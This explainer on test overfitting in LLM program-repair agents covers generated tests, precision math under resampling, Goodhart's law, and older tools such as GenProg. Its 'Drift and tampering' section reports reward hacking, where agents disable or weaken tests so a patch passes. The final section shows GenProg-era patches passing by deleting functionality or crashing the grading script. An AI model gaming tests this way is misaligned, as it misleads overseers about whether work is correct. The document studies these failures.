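# Overfitting to self-generated tests in LLM program repair

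## How a repair agent uses tests it wrote itself

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in other software. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) traces the field from tools that searched through small edits or filled in templates to today's agents. An agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands until it has a change to submit or has used up its budget.

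The agent starts from an issue (a written bug report or feature request) and produces a patch (a change to the source code). To find out whether the patch works, it runs a test, a short program that feeds the code a chosen input and checks the result. A new issue rarely comes with such a test, so the agent often writes one and works until it passes. This can lead to test overfitting, where the patch passes the tests used to make or choose it but fails other tests.

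### From issue to score

mini-SWE-agent, which many researchers use as a baseline, adds very little to the model beyond a single tool, the command line. The model reads the issue and searches the repository for the code responsible. In the sequence described in *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it then tries to write a test that reproduces the bug, edits the source code, runs the test again, perhaps tries further cases, and submits the patch. If the test still fails after the edit, the model uses the error message to revise the patch and runs the test once more. In some runs, the model edits the code before it writes the test.

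Whether and when a repair agent writes tests depends largely on the model. The agent's default prompt has one line about testing, "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust". *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from late 2025 on the same 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote a test file in 2.4% of its runs and MiniMax M2 in 98.6%. The count covers only files with conventional test names, so it misses checks that a model types straight into the command line. In runs with test files, the first one appeared on average about two fifths of the way through and the last about four fifths.

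Once the agent submits a patch, its own tests no longer count. Researchers score the patch with hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote and the agent never saw. These tests are available because the tasks are old bugs that the developers have already fixed. The standard collection is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the larger SWE-bench collection to remove those with vague issues or unfair tests. Each task pairs an issue with the developers' patch, called the reference fix. A submitted patch resolves the issue if it passes both the fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the buggy version and pass on the reference fix, and the regression tests, which pass on both versions and check that nothing else has broken. Much of the research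 on generated tests relies on this benchmark, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because of leaked solutions and faulty hidden tests, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

### Why the expected result is a guess

Most repositories already contain tests that an agent can run. These tests check behaviour that the developers had in mind before anyone filed the issue, so they can show that a patch has broken existing behaviour but seldom that it has fixed the issue. Developers usually write the test for a bug together with the fix, so while the issue is open, the intended behaviour is described mainly in prose. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* that the agent also does not know which old tests should still pass after the fix, since a correct fix may change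 behaviour that an old test checks.

A generated test fills this gap with an inference. The input is often easy to choose because the reporter has given an example, but the expected result is harder, since the model has to work it out from the wording of the issue, the surrounding code and what it learned in training about how such programs behave. The test is therefore a learned proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Once written, it looks exactly like a developer's test and returns the same unambiguous pass or fail, however uncertain the model's reading of the issue was.

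The same model usually writes both the patch and the tests from the same issue text. If it misunderstands the issue, it may repeat the mistake in both. The patch will then pass the tests, but that pass is no evidence that the patch is correct.

### Refinement, selection and stopping

In refinement, the agent repeatedly revises one patch in response to test results. A failing test produces an error message, which the agent uses to move the code towards whatever the test checks.

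In selection, a system uses tests to choose among several patches. Agentless, a repair system that follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting an agent decide what to do next, generates up to 40 candidate patches for an issue and a test that reproduces the bug, then uses the test to filter the candidates. The test affects which patch is chosen but not how any patch is written. Some systems combine selection with refinement and have the model alternate between improving the code and improving the tests.

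An agent can also use a test to decide when to stop. The refinement loop that Ahmed and colleagues built declares success and stops as soon as the generated test fails on the buggy version and passes on the candidate patch. Otherwise it continues for up to 15 rounds. An agent such as mini-SWE-agent has no fixed stopping rule, so the model decides when it has done enough. A passing test strongly influences that decision because it is, as Xu and Wu write, "the closest thing the agent has to empirical confirmation".

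### False passes and false failures

A generated test can mislead in two directions.

| | Generated test passes | Generated test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patch is correct | The agent submits a good patch | False failure: the agent rewrites correct code |
| Patch is incorrect | False pass: the agent stops too early | The agent learns of a real fault and keeps working |

After a false pass, the agent has no reason to keep looking for a fix. When the agent is choosing among patches, a false pass also ranks a bad patch equal to a good one. A test can produce a false pass without containing an error. Xu and Wu give the example of a date-formatting routine that mishandles regional date conventions. The agent edits the routine, then writes a test that imports the module and checks that the output is a string. The test passes, but it would have passed before the edit too, because the bug had nothing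 to do with the output's type. Running the test on the buggy version first would expose this mistake, but it would not expose a test that fails there for the right reason and still covers too little.

A false failure during refinement leads the agent to change a correct patch because it appears broken. During selection, the agent discards the correct patch instead. Tests that produce false failures are common. Guo and colleagues gave mini-SWE-agent three specialised test generators in turn, on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and ran the resulting tests against the reference fix. Depending on the generator, the test for between 30 and 58 of the issues failed on both the buggy version and the reference fix. An agent that must pass such a test cannot submit the developers' fix.

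The harm was smaller than you would expect from those counts. With the generator e-Otter++, the test failed on the reference fix for 50 issues, and the agent still resolved 37 of them, two fewer than the unmodified agent did. An agent can evidently resolve an issue despite a wrong test, and a difference of two issues could be chance. But a loop that revises a patch to pass the test can break a patch that worked. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ahmed and colleagues found two patches that resolved their issues before refinement but not after. Their loop allowed the model to correct the test instead of the code, but the model seldom did so. In 18 of the 22 cases where refinement ended in a pass, it had changed only the code.

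### The Django JSONField issue

In the same paper's worked example, the task django-12308, a generated test first catches a real fault and then helps to produce a new one. Django is a Python web framework whose admin site lets staff view and edit database records. Some records contain JSON, a text format for structured data that requires double quotes around strings. When a JSON field was read-only, the admin site displayed it as a Python dictionary, `{'foo': 'bar'}`, which is not valid JSON.

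Gagaro (2020), in *JSONField are not properly displayed in admin when they are readonly*, reported the fault in January 2020 and suggested that `display_for_field`, the function that turns a stored value into text for the page, should call the field's `prepare_value` method. Gagaro advised against directly calling `json.dumps`, Python's standard function for writing JSON, because of `InvalidJSONInput`, Django's label for text that does not parse as JSON. Until the developers committed their fix in May, the ticket was the main statement of what the code should do.

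The first patch in the example used `prepare_value` and failed the generated test because of a real bug in the patch. Django has two classes named `JSONField`, one for the database column and one for the box in an editing form. `prepare_value` belongs to the form class, but `display_for_field` receives an instance of the column class. *REDO* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2024), a study of runtime errors in agents' patches, shows another agent's patch for the same task crashing with the message "'JSONField' object has no attribute 'prepare_value'".

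Refinement then produced a second patch, which calls `json.dumps` directly and returns the admin site's placeholder for empty values if the call raises an error. The generated test contains one simple dictionary, which `json.dumps` converts correctly, so the test passes and the loop ends.

The hidden test contains four values: a nested dictionary, a list, a string, and a dictionary whose key is a tuple (a fixed sequence of items). The revised patch handles the first three. JSON cannot represent a tuple as a key, and Python's *json* module raises a `TypeError` for such a key by default, according to its documentation. The revised patch catches the error and displays the placeholder, as if the field were empty, but the hidden test requires the dictionary in its ordinary Python form. Django's own code produces that form by falling back on its general display function, as shown by the version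 5.0.6 source in a later ticket by Dudnik, *Incorrect represent empty list from JSONField in ChangeList*.

The buggy version had displayed that fourth value correctly because it printed every dictionary in Python form, so the revised patch fixed the reported fault but broke something that had worked. Tuple keys are unusual in a JSON field, but the same branch would also hide more plausible data. Plain `json.dumps` cannot write values such as dates. A field can have a custom encoder for them, but the revised patch never passes it on.

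In the issue, Gagaro had advised against the direct call because some values are not valid JSON, but the revised patch makes that call anyway. The generated test didn't check for such values, so the patch could ignore the warning and still pass. Such failures were not rare. With the stronger of their two models, Ahmed and colleagues found that more than a fifth of the patches that passed the generated test failed the hidden ones.

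A later bug in the same function shows that a sounder test can also let a faulty fix pass. In django-13512, the admin site displayed Chinese and other non-ASCII characters in JSON fields as escape codes, both in the editing form and on the read-only page. The generated test that Guo and colleagues examined was a valid fail-to-pass test, failing on the buggy version and passing on the reference fix, but it checked only the form. The agent corrected the form, saw the test pass and submitted its patch, leaving the escape codes on the read-only page. The developers' fix for django-12308 had introduced the escaping on that page, and the hidden test for that fix could not detect it because none of the test's four values contained a non-ASCII character.

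### Drift and tampering

In both Django runs, the agent had a failing test, changed the code until the test passed, and stopped. This required no intent to cheat, and it would have been good practice if the test had fully and correctly stated the intended behaviour. Disabling a test to get a pass, by contrast, would be wrong however good the test was. Ahmed and colleagues class it as reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole that raises a model's score while defeating the purpose of the score. They cite work by Baker and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on coding tasks led frontier models to do it.

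Legitimate test edits are harder to distinguish from tampering when the agent wrote the test itself. Generated tests are often wrong, and an agent should be able to correct a mistaken expectation after rereading the issue. But that correction can look identical in the code to tampering, where the agent weakens the expectation because its patch doesn't meet it. Banning test edits would prevent tampering but also block legitimate corrections. A ban would have made no difference to the JSONField patch, which passed its test without any change to the test.

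## Theory of optimising patches against an imperfect test

The revised JSONField patch passed its generated test but was still wrong. How often this happens depends on three numbers: the chance p that a patch is correct before any test runs, the chance t that a correct patch passes the generated test, and the chance f that an incorrect patch passes. False failures make t less than 1, and false passes make f more than 0.

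### How much a pass is worth

A patch is correct and passes with probability pt. It is incorrect and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The share of passing patches that are correct, known as the precision, is therefore

P(correct | pass) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' rule, and *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives it for any verifier, meaning any procedure that accepts or rejects a model's answers. Before the test, the odds that the patch is correct are p to 1 − p, and a pass multiplies them by t/f. If a test passes 80% of correct patches and 20% of incorrect ones, a pass multiplies the odds by four. If it passes both kinds equally often, a pass leaves the odds unchanged, even if the test never fails a correct patch.

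When f is larger than t, a pass counts against the patch. Generated tests may sometimes be this bad. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct human implementation and on wrong implementations of the same request. The suites passed the correct code in 30% to 56% of cases and the wrong code in 16% to 87%. Suites from Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on correct code, 56%, but they also passed 87% of the wrong implementations. For GLM-5.2 the figures were 42% and about 17%, so a pass was stronger evidence that the code was correct, even though the suites failed correct code more often. These comparisons are rough because *BOBA* could measure f only on repositories where the model itself had produced a wrong implementation, seven for Fable 5 and 20 for GLM-5.2.

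### Why resampling cannot raise precision

Suppose a system keeps generating patches for one task until one of them passes. Each patch is a fresh attempt with the same p, and the test never changes. Every attempt then passes with probability

s = pt + (1 − p)f

The system reaches attempt k only if the previous k − 1 attempts failed, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1). On that attempt, it accepts a correct patch with probability pt and accepts a patch, correct or not, with probability s. The share of accepted patches that are correct is therefore pt/s at every attempt, because earlier failures affect only how likely the system is to reach that attempt.

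More attempts do make it more likely that something passes. With up to N attempts, the chance of ending with a correct patch is

(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds when a system generates all N patches first and picks at random among those that pass. The formula's second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate rises towards a limit of pt/s. For systems that score patches and submit the top one, the limit is the precision among the highest-scoring patches.

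Raising the ceiling requires better patches or a better test. A stricter test usually lowers both t and f, and it raises the ceiling if f falls by the larger factor. If only 5% of patches are correct, a test that passes 80% of correct and 20% of incorrect patches gives a precision of 17%. A test that passes 40% and 2% gives 51%, although it rejects more than half of the correct patches. The search also takes longer with the stricter test, because the average number of attempts needed to get a pass, 1/s, rises from about four to 26.

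By that formula, a search with a perfect test would take 20 attempts on average for the same task, because only one patch in 20 is correct. The looser test ends the search after four mainly because it accepts wrong patches.

### An easy task and a hard one

Precision can fall across a collection of tasks even though it stays constant on each one. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 60% of patches correct, and half are hard, with 5% correct. In both groups, the test passes 80% of correct patches and 20% of incorrect ones.

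On an easy task, an attempt produces an accepted correct patch 48% of the time and an accepted wrong one 8% of the time, so precision, the share of accepted patches that are correct, is 86%. On a hard task, the rates are 4% and 19%, and precision is 17%. With one attempt per task, most accepted patches come from easy tasks, and overall precision is 66%. With unlimited attempts, every task eventually gets an accepted patch, so easy and hard tasks count equally and overall precision falls to 52%, the average of 86% and 17%.

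The table assumes that a correct patch earns 1, a wrong patch costs 1, and submitting nothing is worth 0.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Tasks given a wrong patch | Accepted patches that are correct | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 13.5% | 66% | 0.125 |
| 2 | 38.1% | 22.6% | 63% | 0.155 |
| 5 | 48.5% | 37.1% | 57% | 0.113 |
| 10 | 50.9% | 45.4% | 53% | 0.055 |
| Unlimited | 51.6% | 48.4% | 52% | 0.031 |

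Compared with a single attempt, unlimited attempts nearly double the number of tasks solved but cut the net value by three quarters. The best policy here is to stop after two attempts. An attempt on an easy task gains 0.40 on average, and one on a hard task loses 0.15. Easy and hard tasks are equally common at first, but in each round the test rejects the patches for 77% of the remaining hard tasks and 44% of the remaining easy ones. The chance that a task is hard is therefore 64% after one rejection and 94% after five. From the third round on, the losses on hard tasks outweigh the gains on easy ones.

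If wrong patches carry no penalty, as in a benchmark that counts only resolved issues, more attempts always look better. Even a single test can look harmful by that measure, because it also discards correct patches. Submitting every first patch untested would solve 32.5% of these tasks, compared with 26% after testing. Iyengar found such a loss on SWE-bench Verified. When an agent had one attempt per issue, filtering out patches that an LLM had rated poorly cut the resolved rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The filter began to help once the agent had further attempts.

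False failures can also hide false passes in summary statistics. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, define an evaluation gap as the pass rate on the tests the builder can see minus the pass rate on hidden ones. With one attempt each, 39.5% of the patches in the example pass the generated test and 32.5% are correct, so the gap is seven points, even though a third of the accepted patches are wrong. The gap is small because 6.5% of all patches are false failures, which offset nearly half of the 13.5% that are false passes.

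### Evidence from coding benchmarks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) identified the limit on resampling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, which challenged the hope that a cheap, weak model could match a strong one by trying often enough. Their verifier was the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. To judge whether solutions were actually correct, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same exercises. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per HumanEval+ task and 50 per MBPP+ task.

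One HumanEval exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A solution from the model CodeGen-6B picked out the positive numbers but also converted each one to an integer. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, precision was so low that even unlimited attempts would have left them less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. Tasks with poor original tests accounted for most of the effect.

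"False positive rate" can mean two things here, and they move in opposite directions as models improve. Stroebl and colleagues show that the share of wrong solutions among those accepted falls. Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong solutions that pass, and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so a fixed set of tests catches a smaller share of them. Both results are consistent with the formula. If every correct solution passes, a weak model that is right 10% of the time with f at 1.5% has a precision of 88%, while a strong model that is right 90% of the time with f at 31% has a precision of 97%. The strong model's precision is higher because it produces far fewer wrong solutions, even though a much larger share of them pass.

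To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each accepted wrong solution a penalty between 0 and 8. They ignored the cost of computation. At a penalty of 4, the optimum was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, and at high enough penalties it was zero. At low penalties, the optimum was much higher for the Code Llama models than for the Llama 3.1 models, because the Code Llama models' share of false passes grew slowly with further attempts.

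They attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard tasks, and the worked example above is a variant of their model. Using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they treated 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of solutions correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accepted every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Even so, making more than three attempts was not worthwhile at any of the costs they plotted, from 0.7 to 2.

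These experiments used human-written tests on short functions, and the models are now old, so the exact optima are weak evidence about current repair agents. The paper leaves model-written tests as an open question, but predicts that their quality would vary between models and that they would produce false failures, which could widen the gap between weak and strong models.

False failures do more damage than their average rate suggests, because they come in clusters. A generated test that checks for the wrong behaviour rejects every correct patch for that issue. Suppose that, for the same easy task, t is 80% because four tests in five accept all correct patches and the fifth accepts none. With one attempt, precision is 86%, as before. With unlimited attempts, the loop continues until something passes, and under the faulty test only wrong patches can pass. Overall precision falls to 71%, even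 though every task is equally easy. Resampling therefore leaves precision unchanged only for a given task with a given test. Guo and colleagues found that tests that reject even the reference fix are common.

### When patch and test share a misreading

A misunderstanding that affects both the patch and the test can make f very large. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition may fix the function for ordinary lists and then test it only on those, so the patch passes but the original bug remains.

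A small model shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose an issue has one correct reading and one tempting wrong one, and the patch and the test each follow the wrong reading 20% of the time. Assume the patch implements its reading correctly and the test distinguishes the two readings. The patch then passes exactly when it follows the same reading as the test.

If the misreadings are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. The test passes in 68% of cases, and 4/68, or about 6%, of the accepted patches are wrong. If the misreadings always coincide, every patch passes and 20% of the accepted patches are wrong, the same as with no test. The table also includes the case with a correlation of 0.5.

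| Correlation between misreadings | Correct patches that pass (t) | Incorrect patches that pass (f) | All patches that pass | Accepted patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 84% | 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

As the overlap grows, the test appears to get better because more patches pass and false failures disappear. An agent that judges its tests by how smoothly the work goes would prefer the useless test in the bottom row.

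Further tests help only if they come from a new reading of the issue. If three tests are based on independent readings and a patch must pass all three, only 0.4% of accepted patches are wrong, but barely half of the correct patches pass. If all three tests come from the same reading as the patch, 20% of accepted patches are still wrong. A hundred such tests would not lower that share, because a patch that implements the wrong reading passes every test based on that reading. Ten tests from a separate writer who read the issue once catch no more misreadings than one test would, so 6% of accepted patches are still wrong.

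For real issues, the model's 6% can be too high or too low. It is too high when there are several tempting misreadings, because an independent writer is less likely to choose the same one as the agent. It is too low when the test never uses an input on which the readings differ, because a wrong patch then passes even if the test's author understood the issue perfectly. Extra tests from the same reading can still catch slips in the code and cases the agent had in mind but handled badly, but they cannot reveal that the agent had the wrong behaviour in mind. Running the test on the buggy version first does not help much either, since that version often satisfies neither reading.

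How strongly misreadings correlate in practice has to be measured, but there are reasons to expect a strong correlation. Sion and April cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program had correlated failures. Two runs of one language model also share training data and tendencies, and a test writer who sees the patch can copy its mistakes directly. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that tests written after faulty code detect fewer faults than tests written independently. Tao and colleagues have one agent write the test and another the patch, but they caution that separate contexts do not make the errors statistically independent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) notes that when errors correlate strongly, the chance that two checkers both miss a fault approaches the chance that a single checker misses it, rather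 than the product of their individual chances.

Iyengar shows that, given enough samples, a majority vote among correlated checks lowers precision whenever voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. When LLMs judged answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using nine votes instead of one lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the problems, though the average ceiling hardly moved. On GPQA, a set of science questions, most wrong answers did not get a majority vote, and nine votes raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions.

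### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It closely matches test overfitting, where passing the test is the measure and the intended behaviour is the real goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes overfitting in general as a special case of the law, in which the measure is a score on a finite set of samples.

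Gao and colleagues experimented with reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They optimised answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them. Both scores rose at first, but eventually the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

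One of the two optimisation methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and submits the one with the highest proxy score. For this method the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the answers from what the model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. When d is small, the score rises almost linearly with slope α. The β term then bends the curve down, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more data were also more robust. The other method, reinforcement learning, trains the model itself to earn high scores from the proxy. It produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d).

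Gao and colleagues attribute the true score's rise and later fall to different causes. If the proxy score is the true quality plus random noise, picking the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The true score then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but under standard assumptions it still rises. The later fall occurs, on their account, because hard optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and the proxy's scores for such answers stop tracking quality.

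Resampling against a pass/fail test produces only the milder effect, because a patch that passes already has the best possible score. The divergence cannot exceed log(1/s), which is about 0.6 on the easy task above and 1.5 on the hard one. Best-of-n against a graded score has no such limit, and Gao and colleagues reached a divergence of about 10 with n at 60,000. On a single task, success therefore levels off rather than falling. Net value still falls in the worked example because the extra passes come mostly from hard tasks.

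Refinement is closer to the harmful case because the agent sees the error message and changes the patch to satisfy the test. This can raise p, since the message may reveal a real fault, but it can also raise f by showing the agent what this particular test checks. Suppose that revision on the hard task doubles p from 5% to 10% but triples f from 20% to 60%. Precision falls from 17% to 13%, even though more of the patches are correct. If p instead rises to 30% and f only to 40%, precision rises to 46%. With t unchanged, refinement raises precision when the odds of a correct patch grow by a larger factor than f. The resampling formula cannot be used to predict whether this will happen, because it assumes that no attempt uses information from earlier ones.

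Later theory ties the damage to how much information the proxy contains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

K is the allowed divergence, M the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, q the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread in true quality. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. Beyond that point, optimising harder gains nothing without more information about what people want, and doubling the gain takes roughly M⁴ comparisons instead of M. In experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The theorem does not cover software tests, but plausibly an agent with one vague issue also cannot make up for the missing details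 by running more attempts or deriving more tests from the same sentences.

For pass/fail rewards, Dorner and colleagues prove that as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks towards zero, the best policy under reinforcement learning approaches the distribution that resampling until a pass would give. In that limit, its share of correct answers is the same precision, pt/s. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how training progresses under a noisy verifier and predicts that wrong answers die out when t exceeds f and take over when f exceeds t.

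The two results differ on whether wrong answers survive when t exceeds f. *Rate or Fate?* describes the verifier by overall error rates, as if any wrong answer might fail on the next try. But a fixed test passes the same wrong program every time, so the reward does not push training from that program towards a correct one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports measurements with real test suites that let some faulty programs through. The share of false passes drifted down in one group of runs and stayed flat in the other two. A fixed test would produce a flat share, although longer runs might still show a decline. The averages concealed large differences between tasks. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these cases were concentrated in a predictable subset of tasks.

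### Where the analogy breaks down

A repair agent makes fewer attempts than these optimisers, which limits the harm. Even Agentless's 40 patches, treated as best-of-n sampling, correspond to a divergence of at most 2.7, and Tao and colleagues allow only five revisions. However, each revision can be large and well aimed, so a low count does not guarantee weak optimisation. Gao and colleagues similarly warn against comparing divergence across methods, because a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

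Best-of-n sampling picks an answer by its score alone, whereas the agent also reads the issue and can notice when the tests conflict with it. This helps to explain why wrong tests did so little harm in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. But reading the issue doesn't help when the tests are wrong because the agent misread it, since the agent then checks them against the same misreading.

Finally, a system can let the repair agent overrule the test. In Tao and colleagues' system, the agent may submit a failing patch if the generated test appears wrong or too narrow. This keeps a faulty test from blocking a correct patch, but it does not stop an incorrect patch that passes, because the system submits a patch as soon as it passes, without further review by the agent.

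### Is overfitting undecidable?

In *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair*, Al-Bataineh (2026) argues that better engineering can never eliminate overfitting. Al-Bataineh counts a patch as correct only if it meets the specification on every input, including those outside the tests. The paper appeared in April 2026 in the new-ideas track of the International Conference on Software Engineering.

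By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Meeting a specification is usually such a property, so no general procedure can sort all patches into correct and incorrect. Al-Bataineh concludes from this that overfitting is "an inherent boundary of the problem itself."

Al-Bataineh lists some exceptions. If a program accepts only finitely many inputs, a checker can in principle try them all. Correctness is also decidable for code without loops and for checks that cover only a bounded number of steps. Al-Bataineh adds that the result doesn't make repair tools useless or overfitting impossible to reduce.

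Even with these qualifications, "unavoidable" is too strong. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that accepts every correct patch and rejects every incorrect one, but it allows a checker that accepts only patches it can prove correct. In the terms used above, f can be zero as long as t is below 1. A repair tool with such a checker would never submit an overfitting patch, though it would often submit nothing.

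The theorem also assumes a specification, which an agent working on an open issue lacks. One of Al-Bataineh's examples is a program whose intended response to negative numbers is implicit, and the slides use Rice's theorem to argue that no oracle can infer the true intent from tests. That conclusion is right, but for a simpler reason. Infinitely many programs agree on any finite set of tests and differ elsewhere, so the tests don't contain enough information to determine the intent, even with unlimited computing power. A checker that tried every input of a small program against a misread specification would still approve the wrong patch.

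Undecidability also does not predict how often overfitting occurs. The same theorem applies whether a test lets through 1% of incorrect patches or 90%. Al-Bataineh proposes reporting the proportion of possible inputs left unverified as a measure of risk. For a program with unlimited inputs, any finite set of tests leaves practically all of them unverified, so the measure could not distinguish a careful test suite from a careless one. In the Django JSONField case, one more test value would have exposed the faulty patch, so undecidability was not the obstacle.

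## Experiments on repair tools before language models

Researchers measured test overfitting years before language models wrote patches. The repair tools of that time started from developer-written tests, including at least one that failed because of the bug. Even with this advantage over agents that write their own tests, most of the patches these tools produced for real programs were wrong. The experiments also established the standard way to detect overfitting, which is to repair a program with one set of tests and score the patch with another.

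### Searching for any edit that passes

A generate-and-validate tool takes a program and a test suite, and needs no description of what the program is for. The passing tests represent behaviour to preserve, and the failing tests represent the bug. The tool generates candidate patches, runs the tests on each and stops when one passes them all.

GenProg, a well-known tool of this kind for C programs, imitates evolution. It finds statements that run during the failing tests, then deletes code there or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program. The copying relies on the assumption that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another. Candidates that pass more tests are more likely to survive into the next round, where GenProg combines and mutates them. TrpAutoRepair, also published as RSRepair, instead tries random single edits and drops a candidate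 as soon as it fails a test.

Early evaluations counted a bug as fixed if a patch passed the tests. By that measure, GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. But GenProg accepted a patch only if it passed those same tests, so the count could not reveal overfitting.

### Two test suites for every program

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used one set of tests to repair programs and another to score the repairs. They collected 998 faulty C programs that students had submitted for six small assignments in an introductory course, such as finding the median of three numbers or turning a score into a grade. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

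Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the written requirements, choosing an input from each group of similar cases. The researchers made the other with KLEE, a symbolic execution tool that finds inputs for each possible path through a program. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand until the suite covered every branch. The expected results came from this working solution, so the researchers did not have to guess them.

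In the main experiment, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair used the instructor's tests to try to repair the 778 versions that passed some of those tests and failed others. Each tool made 20 attempts per version with each size of test suite. GenProg found a passing patch for 60% of the versions and TrpAutoRepair for 57%. The median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the KLEE tests, which means it failed about two of the six to ten KLEE tests for its assignment.

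Some patches made the program worse. When a program already passed most of the instructor's tests, TrpAutoRepair's patches tended to break more of the KLEE tests than they fixed, and GenProg's patches brought almost no net gain.

Smith and colleagues also gave the tools random samples containing a quarter, a half or three quarters of the instructor's tests. Patches made with more tests passed more of the KLEE suite. This trend was statistically clear for both tools but explained little of the variation between patches. Overfitting remained even when the tools had all of the instructor's tests.

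The origin of the tests mattered more. Patches made with the KLEE tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches made with the instructor's tests did on KLEE's. The KLEE suite covered every branch of a correct solution, so branch coverage alone does not make a suite safe to use for repair.

One student's program for finding the median of three numbers passed six of the seven instructor tests and five of the six KLEE tests. It returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg used the KLEE tests to produce a patch that returns the third number in almost every case where the second is smaller than the first. The patched program passes all six KLEE tests because the only one whose second number is smaller than its first is `med(2, 0, 1)`, where the third number is the median. But it returns 8 for `med(6, 2, 8)` and 2 for `med(8,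 6, 2)`, and the student's program had correctly returned 6 for both.

Two proposed remedies did little to reduce overfitting. The first was GenProg's trimming of unnecessary edits from its patches, but the trimmed patches overfitted as much as the untrimmed ones. The second was voting, which meant running three or more patches for the same bug and taking the most common output. Voting gave no significant improvement for patches generated with the instructor's tests, because they were too alike. It helped only TrpAutoRepair's poorer patches, generated with the KLEE tests, and the gain was negligible.

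### Novice programmers overfitted too

The students had worked under similar conditions. They could submit a program as often as they liked, and each time the course's grading system showed them how many of the instructor's tests the program passed, but not the tests themselves. Their final versions also often failed some of the KLEE tests. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and either tool, although the students' results varied more.

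In this early work, the students most resemble a language-model agent, because they read a task description and reacted to test results. But the comparison cannot show that the test results caused their mistakes, because a student who misread the assignment could have failed the same KLEE tests without any feedback.

### Passing by deleting functionality

Results from 20-line programs may not apply to real software. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches behind GenProg's reported successes on large C programs. They called a patch plausible if it produced the right output for every test in the suite, and correct if it repaired the defect.

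Of GenProg's 414 published patches, 304 were not even plausible, meaning they gave a wrong output on at least one of the tests they had supposedly passed. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error and did not check its output. For the programming language PHP, the patched interpreter also ran the script that evaluated the test results, so a patch could pass by making that script crash.

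| Tool | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

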